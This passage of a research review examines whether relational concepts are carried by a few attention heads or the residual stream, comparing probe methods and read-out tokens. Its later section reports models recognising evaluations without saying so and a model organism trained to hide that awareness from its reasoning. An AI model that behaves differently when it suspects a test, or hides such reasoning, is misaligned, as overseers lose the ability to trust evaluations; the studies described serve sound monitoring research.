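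In these short prompts, the choice between Anna's view and reality therefore depended on only a few token positions, and a small part of the residual stream was enough to control it. This is evidence against the idea that the residual stream blurs relational information too much for it to be usable. Steele and colleagues didn't test individual heads, so the signal at the end of the question could come from a few heads or many.

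### Who is speaking, and to whom

The closest head-level study of speaker identity is *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026), which used audio. Das gave three audio language models recordings of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of the speakers talked about. The models described the right speaker's topic on 6 to 16 per cent of trials. Das then picked 100 heads in each model, 6 to 10 per cent of the total, and forced them to attend to one speaker's part of the recording. With this change, the models described that speaker's topic on 91 to 99 per cent of trials.

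Most of these heads weren't specific to audio. Das gave a related text-only model six written passages with a question about one of them and found the 100 heads whose attention best followed the question. Between 66 and 74 of them matched the heads found with audio, while about 20 would match by chance. In the audio models, the heads found with text redirected the description on 81 to 95 per cent of trials. A random set of 100 heads did so on 12.5 and 15 per cent of trials in two of the models but 45 per cent in the third, so the advantage of the heads found with text is less certain there.

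The choice of heads also depended on the ranking method. Das compared two rankings, one by the amount of attention a head gave to the right speaker and one by the share of its audio attention that went to that speaker. In one model, Ultravox, the top 100 heads from each ranking had only four in common. The top 100 by amount steered the model to the chosen speaker on 1.7 per cent of trials, while the top 100 by share did so on 99 per cent.

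These heads probably select a passage regardless of who is speaking. The written version of the task identified passages by number, and the intervention directed the heads' attention to a span of tokens without using any information about the speaker. As with the decision heads in multiple choice, a limited set of heads can control which part of the input the model uses without representing a relationship. The models also did poorly on the task before the intervention, so the result shows what the heads can do under intervention, which may differ from what they normally do.

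Nobody appears to have studied the addressee in a comparable way. Sofroniew and colleagues came close when they found separate directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but those directions come from the residual stream and concern feelings. A direct test could use a three-person conversation in which Ana says "I need you to leave", and change only whether she has turned to Ben or to Carla. Researchers could then patch one head at a time between the two versions and count how many it takes to change which person the model predicts will leave.

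## The view that the measurement creates the difference

According to a third view, the apparent difference between relational and valence concepts comes from the measurement: the stories researchers choose, the formula they use to find a direction, and the place in the model where they read it. Averages over the residual stream could blur trust even if trust doesn't depend on a few heads. If this view is right, a better measurement of the same residual stream should recover the blurred concept, however many heads wrote it there.

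### How an average can miss a clear signal

In a toy example, the residual stream has only two directions, $u$ and $v$. Along $u$, stories about trust average 1 higher than other stories, and individual stories have a standard deviation of 0.5. The direction $v$ tracks the story's setting, such as a living room or an office, which is unrelated to trust, and its standard deviation is 5. But the researcher has only a few trust stories, and most of them happen to be set in living rooms, so they average 3 higher along $v$ than the other stories.

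An accident of this size is ordinary. The average of three stories has a standard error of 5/√3, or about 2.9, along $v$.

We want to know how well a probe would do on new stories, in which trust and setting are unrelated. *HalluTracer*, a method that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed to predict false answers, uses a standard formula for this. For a probe with weights $w$,

$$J = \frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{J/2}\right)$$

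where $d$ is the gap between the class averages on the new stories, $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances within each class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that differences between the scores of positive and negative examples are normally distributed. Here $d = (1, 0)$, because the accident is gone, and the variances are 0.25 along $u$ and 25 along $v$. Three probes give very different results:

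1. The difference of means uses the gaps in the original sample as weights, so $w = (1, 3)$. On new stories the gap in its scores is 1, and their variance is 1 × 0.25 + 9 × 25 = 225.25. This gives $J$ = 0.0044 and an AUROC of Φ(0.047) = 0.52.
2. A linear probe weighted by the inverse covariance divides each gap by its variance, so $w$ = (1/0.25, 3/25) = (4, 0.12). The gap is 4 and the variance is 16 × 0.25 + 0.0144 × 25 = 4.36. This gives $J$ = 3.67 and an AUROC of Φ(1.35) = 0.91.
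3. A probe that reads $u$ alone has $w = (1, 0)$, a gap of 1 and a variance of 0.25. This gives $J$ = 4 and an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

All three probes read the same residual stream, so the signal was available to each of them. The difference of means missed it because it gave the setting three times as much weight as trust. More stories would help only slowly. With 300 trust stories, a typical chance difference along $v$ would be about 0.29, and the difference of means would still reach only 0.68.

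Suppose that one head writes along $u$ and not along $v$. The three results for the stream would be the same whether one head or 500 heads wrote along $u$. But a difference of means on that one head's output would reach 0.92, which could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that trust is represented in the head and not in the stream.

The same arithmetic can produce a difference between trust and valence. Suppose valence shifts its own direction by 10 with a spread of 5. The gap is twice the spread, as it was for trust, so the two concepts are equally easy to separate. With the same accidental difference in the settings, the difference of means has the weights (10, 3), which give $J$ = 10,000/2,725 = 3.67 and an AUROC of 0.91. The difference of means would detect valence well and trust hardly at all, even if the model used the same number of heads for both. These numbers are invented,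 but valence did dominate the differences between emotional texts in *Nine Emotion Centroids*.

### When a difference of means is the right tool

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why neither formula is better for every purpose. They call the difference of means a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A probe is a filter, and its direction differs from the pattern in order to cancel out whatever else varies. The difference of means recovers the true pattern only if everything other than the concept is balanced across the examples.

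Fel and colleagues achieved this balance with photographs. To find the direction for a land or water background, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, so the birds cancelled out. Doing the same for trust would mean writing every story twice in the same setting, once with trust and once without. This would remove the accidental gap along $v$, and the difference of means would reach 0.92.

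They then used the direction to train an image classifier not to rely on the background. With the difference of means, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was above 94 per cent. With a pure filter, it was about 61 to 63 per cent, because the filter put little weight on the most variable parts of the background signal, which the classifier could still use. A difference of means is therefore a good way to specify a concept when the examples are balanced, but using it to detect a concept is risky when they aren't.

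### What the directions in Overstreet's project followed

The later history of Overstreet's project resembles the invented example. Overstreet had already found poor directions early on 18 April, about 18 hours before he proposed the attention-head circuit. Four families of emotion did not form clusters of similar directions: anger, excited joy, sexual feelings and social warmth (which included gratitude, admiration and compassion). He wrote 22 stories in four fixed scenes, one scene for each family. The scene for social warmth was a friend leaving at the end of a long evening. After retraining, all four families clustered in the deep layers.

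Social warmth is the log's closest example of a blurred relational concept. It responded to new stories as the other three families did, without anyone reading individual heads. However, the new stories gave each family its own scene, so the new clusters may partly have reflected the scenes.

That evening, after his diagnostic for heads had produced no published result, Overstreet looked for ways to "denoise" the difference of means. He adopted a software library that, he noted, also offered logistic regression and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and he used PCA in the next runs. In the invented example, PCA on the differences between pairs of stories would pick out the setting almost exactly and give an AUROC of 0.50. Fel and colleagues place the methods on a scale with the probe at one end, the difference of means in between and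 PCA at the other end, so by their account the switch to PCA moved the project further from a probe.

In the first PCA run, the directions for "cozy" and "sensual" had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8 with those for "resigned" and "grief-stricken". Overstreet noticed that all four concepts had stories about a woman moving slowly, alone at home. He added resigned and grieving versions of a scene with a couch and a blanket so that the setting would no longer indicate the emotion. The project then used three settings for each of several concepts. Grief left the cluster, but "content" replaced it, with similarities of 0.68 to 0.82. "Peaceful" also joined after gaining new stories set on the couch and under a tree.

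The project replaced stories with short descriptions that began "I feel" for the concepts with the worst directions. Overstreet listed six of these concepts: terrified, calm, resigned, anticipatory grief, realisation and being "onto something". Being terrified, calm or resigned doesn't require another person. Anticipatory grief usually concerns someone else, but his list didn't include trust, recognition or vulnerability, the examples in his original note.

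The new texts introduced new accidents:

- **Template tokens.** The project wrapped every text in the model's chat format, so all of them ended in the same closing marker. The library read activations at the last token, where the text's content had little influence. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.003 with those from an earlier run.
- **First-person format.** With the chat format removed, seven concepts still used "I feel" descriptions, while 91 used stories in the third person. According to ProofOfConcept (2026), a second account that commits to the project, the two groups leaned in opposite directions along the same five or six dimensions.
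- **Stock phrases.** The seven concepts then received third-person stories with phrases such as "she was terrified". Six of them still clustered, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.71. ProofOfConcept blamed the phrases, because the other stories conveyed emotions without naming them.

Even after the phrases were removed, "aha" had a similarity of 0.66 with "resigned", apparently because the stories for both used the same sentence pattern. "Listless", which had only one story, was close to "grateful" and pointed away from "bored". On 24 April the project began adding neutral texts to the comparison set for every concept, which was another way to balance the examples.

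These diagnoses are a developer's working explanations, and the rewrites often changed several things at once. The diagnoses still fit the third view much better than the conjecture. The directions repeatedly followed something the texts happened to share, even for fear and calm, which averages should capture well if the conjecture is right. The log doesn't rule out that trust also depends on a few heads.

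### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers who study attention heads directly, rather than averaging over the residual stream, still have to choose a measure. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ranked the heads of four models in two ways and got almost entirely different results. They studied seven relations between words, including opposites, translation, and cause and effect, which are relational in a linguistic sense, not a social one. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation for the model to continue, either in open-ended form in English or another language, or as multiple choice.

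The first ranking used activation patching. The researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt so they no longer shared a relation, pairing "house" with "cold" instead of "hot" with "cold". They then inserted each head's average activation from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Only a few heads had a measurable effect.

The second ranking used similarity. A head ranked high if its outputs were more alike for prompts about the same relation, even in different formats, than for prompts about different relations.

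The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the models, and at most four of their top 20. They were still related. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, they shared 28 of their top 100, compared with about 10 for two random sets of 100. Both kinds of head also tended to be in similar layers.

To see what each set carried, the researchers summed the outputs of the top heads. They call the sum a function vector if they selected the heads by patching and a concept vector if they selected them by similarity. They then steered Llama-3.1 70B on prompts that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with the word "salty". A function vector for opposites, taken from open-ended English prompts, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation also carried the format of the answer, and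 it instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

The concept vectors from open-ended English prompts raised "sweet" by 49 points, and those from multiple choice raised it by 35. But the vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. So the heads that represented the relation most consistently weren't the ones that contributed most to the answer. Patching activations from one format into another didn't change this, since it identified the function-vector heads again.

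The choice of method affects any comparison of trust with joy. The sycophancy and persuasion studies found many of their heads by patching, while Overstreet's head concentration compares activations without intervening, so it is closer to the similarity ranking. If one team patched heads for trust and another ranked heads for joy by similarity, they could find two separate sets even if the model handled both concepts with the same heads. The number of heads could also differ, because a concept might have a measurable causal effect through five heads and a consistent representation in 50.

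### Different parts of the same head

The count also depends on where inside a head the researcher looks. In *DISCO*, a steering method, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) measured a head's query, value and output vectors at the final token of a text. They tested Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B on power-seeking, wealth-seeking, truthfulness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). Corrigibility is clearly relational, since it involves deferring to someone.

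Their difference-of-means classifier assigned each text to the class with the nearer average. In both models and for all four concepts, it separated the two classes accurately in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs. A researcher could therefore call corrigibility sparse after measuring outputs, but find it in many more places by measuring queries or values in the same heads. It also isn't obvious what to count as one head, because in Llama-3.1 8B four heads share each set of values.

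The architecture helps to explain the result. The query and value at the final token depend only on that token's residual-stream vector, so anything a classifier can read from them must already be in that vector. The head's output also depends on earlier tokens, where the concept may be weaker. The result is therefore good evidence that the residual stream contains information about corrigibility. It doesn't show that a difference of means on the stream would find that information, because the query and value matrices might filter out other signals, as a head that reads only $u$ would in the invented example.

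Torop and colleagues didn't test joy or any other valence concept, so nobody knows whether queries and values would have the same advantage for valence. Their steering results show that changing these spaces can also influence behaviour, since one of their methods did best in 13 of 16 experiments.

### The token can decide which concept looks weak

The chat format failed in Overstreet's project because of the read-out position, and a larger study shows how much this choice can matter. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted directions for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1 8B. Only some prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage, but all ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. The researchers found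 a direction at each of these tokens and measured how often steering with it produced the intended concept.

| Token used to find the direction | Fears | Moods |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the announcement | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| Marker that closes the announcement | 10.3% | 99.0% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% |

At the opening marker, fears and moods worked about equally well. At the closing marker, which earlier work had used, moods worked almost every time and fears almost never. Someone who tested only the closing marker might conclude that the residual stream represents moods more clearly than fears, and might then look for the fears in individual heads. The choice of token could create a false difference between trust and joy in the same way, although fears and moods are both emotional and so don't test the contrast between relational and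 valence concepts.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately in each layer, taking the one that attended most to the instruction. Average success across the five classes of concept rose to 78.2 per cent, from 49.3 per cent at the closing marker and 61.3 per cent at the best single token. The pattern was similar when they computed the directions by difference of means, PCA or regression, so a better formula doesn't remove the need to choose the right token. These results are for steering, and a token that gives a poor steering direction might still be good enough for a probe.

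### Do heads only look better without training?

In the worked example, weighting by the inverse covariance removed almost all of the head's advantage over the stream. Probe training may likewise explain why Robbani found that heads had an advantage over the stream and Yeo and colleagues did not. If so, this advantage should generally shrink when the probes are trained.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) provides the most direct test of this view. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 41 datasets, then tested them on eight datasets from other kinds of task. They took Llama-2-7B-chat's activations at the last token, separately from attention heads and from the residual stream, and used both kinds of read-out, difference of means and logistic regression.

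| Study | Concept | Read-out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbani | Demographic identity | Untrained | Best heads well ahead of the stream |
| Yeo and colleagues | Trustworthiness of a review | Trained | Stream equal or ahead |
| Genadi and colleagues | Sycophancy in Gemma-3 | Trained | Stream at 99.6%, so heads could gain almost nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Truthfulness | Untrained | Heads at least 3 points ahead |
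| Liu and colleagues | Truthfulness | Trained | Heads at least 3 points ahead |

The first three rows fit the explanation, but they come from different concepts, models and measures, so something other than training could account for the pattern. Only Liu and colleagues tried both read-outs on the same data, and the heads kept their advantage after training, which is evidence against a general rule that training removes it.

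The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the heads could supply information from more places in the model. For each of the 41 datasets, the researchers selected the most accurate heads, then joined all the selected heads into one long input. For the stream, they could select only one layer per dataset. Truthfulness also doesn't involve a second party, so better results from heads here don't support a special role for them in relational concepts.

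So training explains at most some of the disagreement. A better test would use paired stories about trust and joy, and apply both read-outs to single heads, to the residual stream, and to random projections of the stream with the same dimension as a head's output. If the measurement creates the difference, a trained probe should detect both concepts well in the stream, and the heads' remaining advantage should be no larger for trust than for joy. A much larger advantage for trust would favour the conjecture, at least as a claim about reading out the concepts.

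### Few labels and unfamiliar data

Someone who favours heads can fairly reply that a researcher has to estimate the variances, whereas the probe in the worked example already had the correct ones. A residual stream with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million variances and covariances, while a head with 128 numbers has 8,256. The stream in Overstreet's project was wider still, at 5,120 numbers, and his roughly 112 stories were far too few to estimate all its variances and covariances without simplifying assumptions. So a small head might be the only place where a probe can learn what to ignore.

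Guo and colleagues found a smaller-scale case in which such estimates hurt performance. They took one score per layer, from a probe on that layer's best head, and compared a plain average of the scores with a combination weighted using their covariances. The two differed by at most 0.72 AUROC points when data was plentiful, but the weighted version got worse with less data unless the researchers regularised the estimated covariances by pulling them towards a simpler form. This kind of regularisation can also help a probe on the residual stream, so a shortage of labels doesn't automatically favour heads.

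Data that differ from the training examples can also cause problems for a probe on the stream. In the worked example, this probe still gives the setting a little weight, so a large enough change of setting could disturb it, but would not affect a probe on a head that writes only along $u$. Liu and colleagues' comparison supports this part of the reply, since their heads kept their advantage on kinds of task that the probes had not been trained on.

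Their other results suggest that simple averages may also be more reliable on unfamiliar data. When the training set included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression on the heads averaged 79.1 per cent accuracy and the difference of means 71.6 per cent. When the test tasks were new, the difference of means averaged 70.5 per cent and logistic regression 69.2 per cent. The gap was wider in Mistral-7B, at 77.1 to 72.2. So the difference of means, which missed trust in the worked example, can do well when the training data are varied enough for most accidental patterns to cancel out.

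Liu and colleagues also found that head probes trained on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as those trained on 800. Across 41 datasets, that is still 410 training examples, and they used another 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the heads. Someone with only a dozen stories about trust would struggle to pick the right head out of a thousand.

Probes that read from attention heads still generalised poorly when their training data lacked variety. A logistic regression probe on heads, trained only on TruthfulQA, was 82 per cent accurate on that benchmark and 54 per cent accurate on the eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe fell from 77 to 51 per cent. Adding more kinds of training task improved accuracy on new tasks far more than switching from the residual stream to heads did.

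## Reading evaluation awareness from the residual stream

Developers test a model before they release it, but the results are hard to trust if the model behaves better whenever it notices a test. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

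A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch evaluation awareness only if the model writes it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 detected evaluations at a rate of 45.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the evaluation unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

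Anthropic therefore looks at activations too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded that in 43 per cent of them, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. The share was 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. This criterion is stricter than AISI's, which counted any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

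### What the few-heads view predicts

Evaluation awareness looks like a relational concept, since a test needs both a tester and someone to take it. If a model handles it through a few heads, and averages over the residual stream blur it as Overstreet proposed, we would expect three results:

1. A probe on the residual stream works only after the layers that contain those heads, and only at the tokens where they write.
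2. A difference of means does worse than a trained probe.
3. A probe on the best heads beats a probe on the stream when the test data differ from the training data.

The first two results would be weak evidence, because attention has to move the relevant information to the probed token for any concept, and a difference of means can fail simply because the examples are unbalanced. Only the third prediction is directly about heads, and nobody appears to have tested it for evaluation awareness.

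### A direction from 16 pairs of prompts

Researchers began to probe for evaluation awareness in 2025. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) lists Jord Nguyen and colleagues as the first to do so. They found a direction in the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B that separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Abdelnabi and Salem built probes from passages in which a model's own reasoning mentioned a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its Python code only during evaluations, then steered it to act as if it were in deployment.

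Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one describes the speaker as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. The contrast is relational because the prompts differ mainly in who is addressing the model. In each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token for each type of prompt and subtracted the evaluator mean from the user mean. A low score on this difference therefore means that a new prompt looks like an evaluation.

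The test prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real user requests. The probe's AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Averaging only 16 pairs was therefore enough to find a direction that generalized to new prompts, which is evidence against the idea that averages always blur relational concepts.

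MASK prompts differ from WildChat prompts in topic, style and length, so the probe could have separated them without detecting that MASK is a test. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because their 16 pairs match in style and content, but a direction derived from matched pairs can still overlap with a benchmark's style. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5, meaning that the probe tended to rank real user requests as more evaluation-like than the benchmark prompts.

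The largest model, Nemotron-49B, behaved differently from the rest. At the last token, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then dropped to chance. When the researchers averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens, the middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt again, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. This is as informative as 0.7 once the sign is reversed. But the researchers had set the threshold and orientation using two other benchmarks, and the orientation was wrong for MASK. A direction that represented evaluation itself shouldn't change sign between benchmarks.

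### Predicting awareness and producing it

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicted signs of evaluation awareness in the models' outputs. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 3 for these signs. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe and these scores was below 0.19 across all models and layers.

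That figure looks worse than it is, because so few outputs showed any awareness. If we treat the judge's score as a yes or no and count every output separately, the correlation is related to the AUROC by

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\;\left(\text{AUROC} - 0.5\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that show awareness. With $p$ at 5 per cent, even a perfect probe would reach only 0.38. The highest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74.

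But random directions also did fairly well at their best layer. In Qwen3-32B they reached a correlation of 0.134, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the probe did no better than the random directions. So the evidence that the probe predicts stated awareness is weak, even allowing for the rarity of such statements.

The measured rate of awareness also depended on the judge's instructions. A second judge, with a looser scale from 0 to 100, found signs of awareness in 57 to 67 per cent of outputs from the Olmo versions trained beyond the base model, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the strict judge. In most of the extra cases, the model reasoned about a role it had to play, such as a supermarket manager, without mentioning a test.

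Steering with the same direction did change what the models wrote. Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. At the strongest setting, the added vector was as long as an average activation. Steering this strongly shows that the direction can make a model write about evaluations, but it is poor evidence about what normally leads a model to do so.

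### A model that signals its awareness with a symbol

These studies lack a reliable label for whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated. A benchmark prompt is an evaluation whether or not the model recognises it as one, and asking the model afterwards may introduce the idea. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a label by training a "model organism", a model deliberately given a behaviour so that researchers can study it. They started from Qwen3.5-27B, the model in Overstreet's project.

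Training began with about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep printing § in its answers but to leave both § and the evaluation out of its reasoning. With a system prompt identifying it as a member of the fictional family, the model printed § on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8 per cent of WildChat requests. The rate was only 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

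The symbol seems to depend on whether the model believes it is in an evaluation. When the system prompt added that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3 per cent. When it said the opposite, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset with a reported rate.

They then tried to predict the symbol from the residual stream before the model printed it. All their read-outs came from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what § meant. The table gives the AUROC at a token just before the model starts to reason.

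| Read-out | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Difference of means, labelled reasoning | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the next two columns are datasets for studying evaluation awareness. The BBH results are unreliable because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe works well only on WildChat. The probe's median of 0.661 lies between 0.53 and 0.79 and doesn't describe its performance on any of the four datasets.

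The second prediction of the few-heads view fails here. The best of the ten probes is itself a difference of means, computed from reasoning passages that a judge had labelled as showing awareness or not. Among the probes from labelled reasoning, a softmax classifier, which is similar to logistic regression, had the lowest median, at 0.477. The four directions from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The source of the examples evidently mattered more than the formula used to compute the probe.

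The other two read-outs suggest that the probes missed information in the residual stream. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into the words it tends to produce, using the average effect of the later layers. Donnelly and colleagues compared the weight it gave to words about evaluation with the weight it gave to words about deployment. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model further trained to answer questions about an activation. On EvalAwareBench, these methods reached 0.66 and 0.70, while the best probe was at chance.

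Some of that advantage could come from selection, because the researchers tried 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle and reported the best. The original model, without the oracle's training, reached a median of 0.580 with the same choice of versions. Still, both methods read the residual stream rather than individual heads, so their success fits the view that better measurement can recover a blurred concept.

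The direction from the 16 pairs could control the symbol, although it predicted the symbol no better than chance on three of the four datasets. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2 per cent. The steering added only 10 to 12 per cent of the stream's length at each of six layers, which is much weaker than the strongest steering Heidari and colleagues used. This is good evidence that a direction can influence evaluation awareness without being a useful detector of it.

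The original model's directions may no longer fit after so much training. Heidari and colleagues found that the evaluator direction barely changed between later stages of Olmo's training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, which makes reusing the directions reasonable. But the organism's training, unlike Olmo's, was designed to hide evaluation awareness.

### How much the token matters

Applying a probe at a slightly different position in the text can reverse its result. On BBH, the AUROC of the 16-pair direction fell from 0.931 just before the reasoning to 0.427 at its start. Between the same two positions, the AUROC of the probe from labelled reasoning rose from 0.850 to 0.929 on BBH but dropped from 0.794 to 0.640 on WildChat. Further into the reasoning, the probes' scores on WildChat and Triggers were close to chance.

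When Singh and Chaudhary (2026) extracted directions from six small models in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, a fixed position often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker. They switched to the closing bracket after the answer, choosing the exact position separately for each model.

They also measured which tokens of a prompt made a model label it an evaluation. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the prompt's embeddings from zero to their real values in 50 steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

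A probe that averages over a 200-token prompt gives any 10 tokens only 5 per cent of the weight, so it could miss a signal that starts in those tokens and doesn't spread to others. In Manek's results for Gemma 2, an averaged probe became less accurate as the models grew, with its AUROC falling from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models generally used more of the prompt, since averaging should then suit them better.

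The concentration Singh and Chaudhary found is closer to sparsity in position than to sparsity in heads. They wrote their prompts around two kinds of trigger, artificial-looking content and test-like formatting, which may have concentrated the signal further.

### When the best layer comes before any attention

Manek's study most directly tests whether the signal appears only after certain layers. It covered 11 models and computed a difference of means from 203 pairs of prompts, using the token that gave the answer, such as "A" or "B". The test prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each one as evaluation or deployment. The best layer was mostly near the end in small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. It was earlier in the largest models, and among the first few layers in Qwen 14B and 32B.

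In Qwen 14B, the best probe read the vectors entering the first layer. Manek defines relative depth as the layer's number, counting from one, divided by the total. The best layer's relative depth is 0.021, which is 1/48, and the model has 48 layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent evaluation more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early on, but this result points to a simpler explanation for Qwen 14B.

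No attention head has run at that point, so each vector depends only on its own token. The direction could reflect only which answer letters were paired with "evaluation" more often. Its average score over a prompt is effectively a weighted word count, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.754, higher than the best layer of Qwen 32B or 7B. The probe must have detected vocabulary differences between the two halves of the dataset. This result contradicts the first prediction, but only because the probe apparently did not measure evaluation awareness.

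The late peaks in the smaller models fit equally well with a few heads writing the signal late, hundreds of heads doing so, or a signal that was present earlier in a form a linear probe couldn't read. Manek notes that patching or ablation would be needed to tell whether the signal is computed late or only becomes readable late.

### Moving the format from one context to another

Benchmarks look different from ordinary conversations, and language models can detect the difference. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The best AUROC fell to 0.622 on 5,733 prompts in which both evaluation and deployment requests could have either a benchmark format or a casual one.

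Gemma-2-9B's score, based on the model's own answers rather than a probe, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It was right about more than 90 per cent of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in the same format, so it had been recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues also cite a study by Viliana Devbunova, who found the same weakness in ordinary probes. Her probes, trained on benchmarks and chats, mostly tracked format, but she recovered a real signal about context by using examples that separated context from format.

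Another of their experiments seems at first to support the few-heads view. On SAD prompts, a logistic regression probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 even after rewrites that made the models' own answers much worse. Differences of means reached at most 0.86 on the same dataset. This gap matches the second prediction, that trained probes would do better.

However, the comparison isn't fair, because the logistic regression probe was trained on other SAD prompts, while the differences of means came from separate pairs of prompts. The rewrites also kept each prompt's meaning, so a probe could still have relied on the prompt's topic. To isolate the effect of the probe's formula, researchers would have to fit both kinds of probe to the same examples and test them on prompts that separate format from purpose.

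### Neurons, but no heads so far

No published study appears to have traced evaluation awareness to particular attention heads. The closest work, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), examines MLP neurons. The researchers collected reasoning from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, that included sentences stating it was probably being tested. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning, then fixed the top 5,000 at their average activation in the other sentences.

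Across QwQ and three versions of Olmo 3, changing the selected neurons reduced the rate at which the models mentioned tests from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent, while changing random neurons had little effect. The 5,000 selected neurons are less than 0.3 per cent of QwQ's roughly 1.8 million MLP neurons. Stated evaluation awareness therefore depends causally on a small fraction of MLP neurons, at least in these models.

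The neurons may mainly help the model write about tests. Feng and colleagues selected them using sentences about tests, and one of them promotes the words "test", "testing" and "tests". To look for an effect on unstated awareness, they used a difference-of-means probe with an AUROC of 0.814. They applied it before the model had written anything, with 30,000 neurons held fixed. The score moved away from evaluation by 1.98, but with random neurons it moved by 1.07, more than half as much. The evidence that the neurons affect unstated awareness is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they affect what the model states.

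Attention must already have brought the evidence from the rest of the prompt to these neurons, but either one head or several hundred could have done this.

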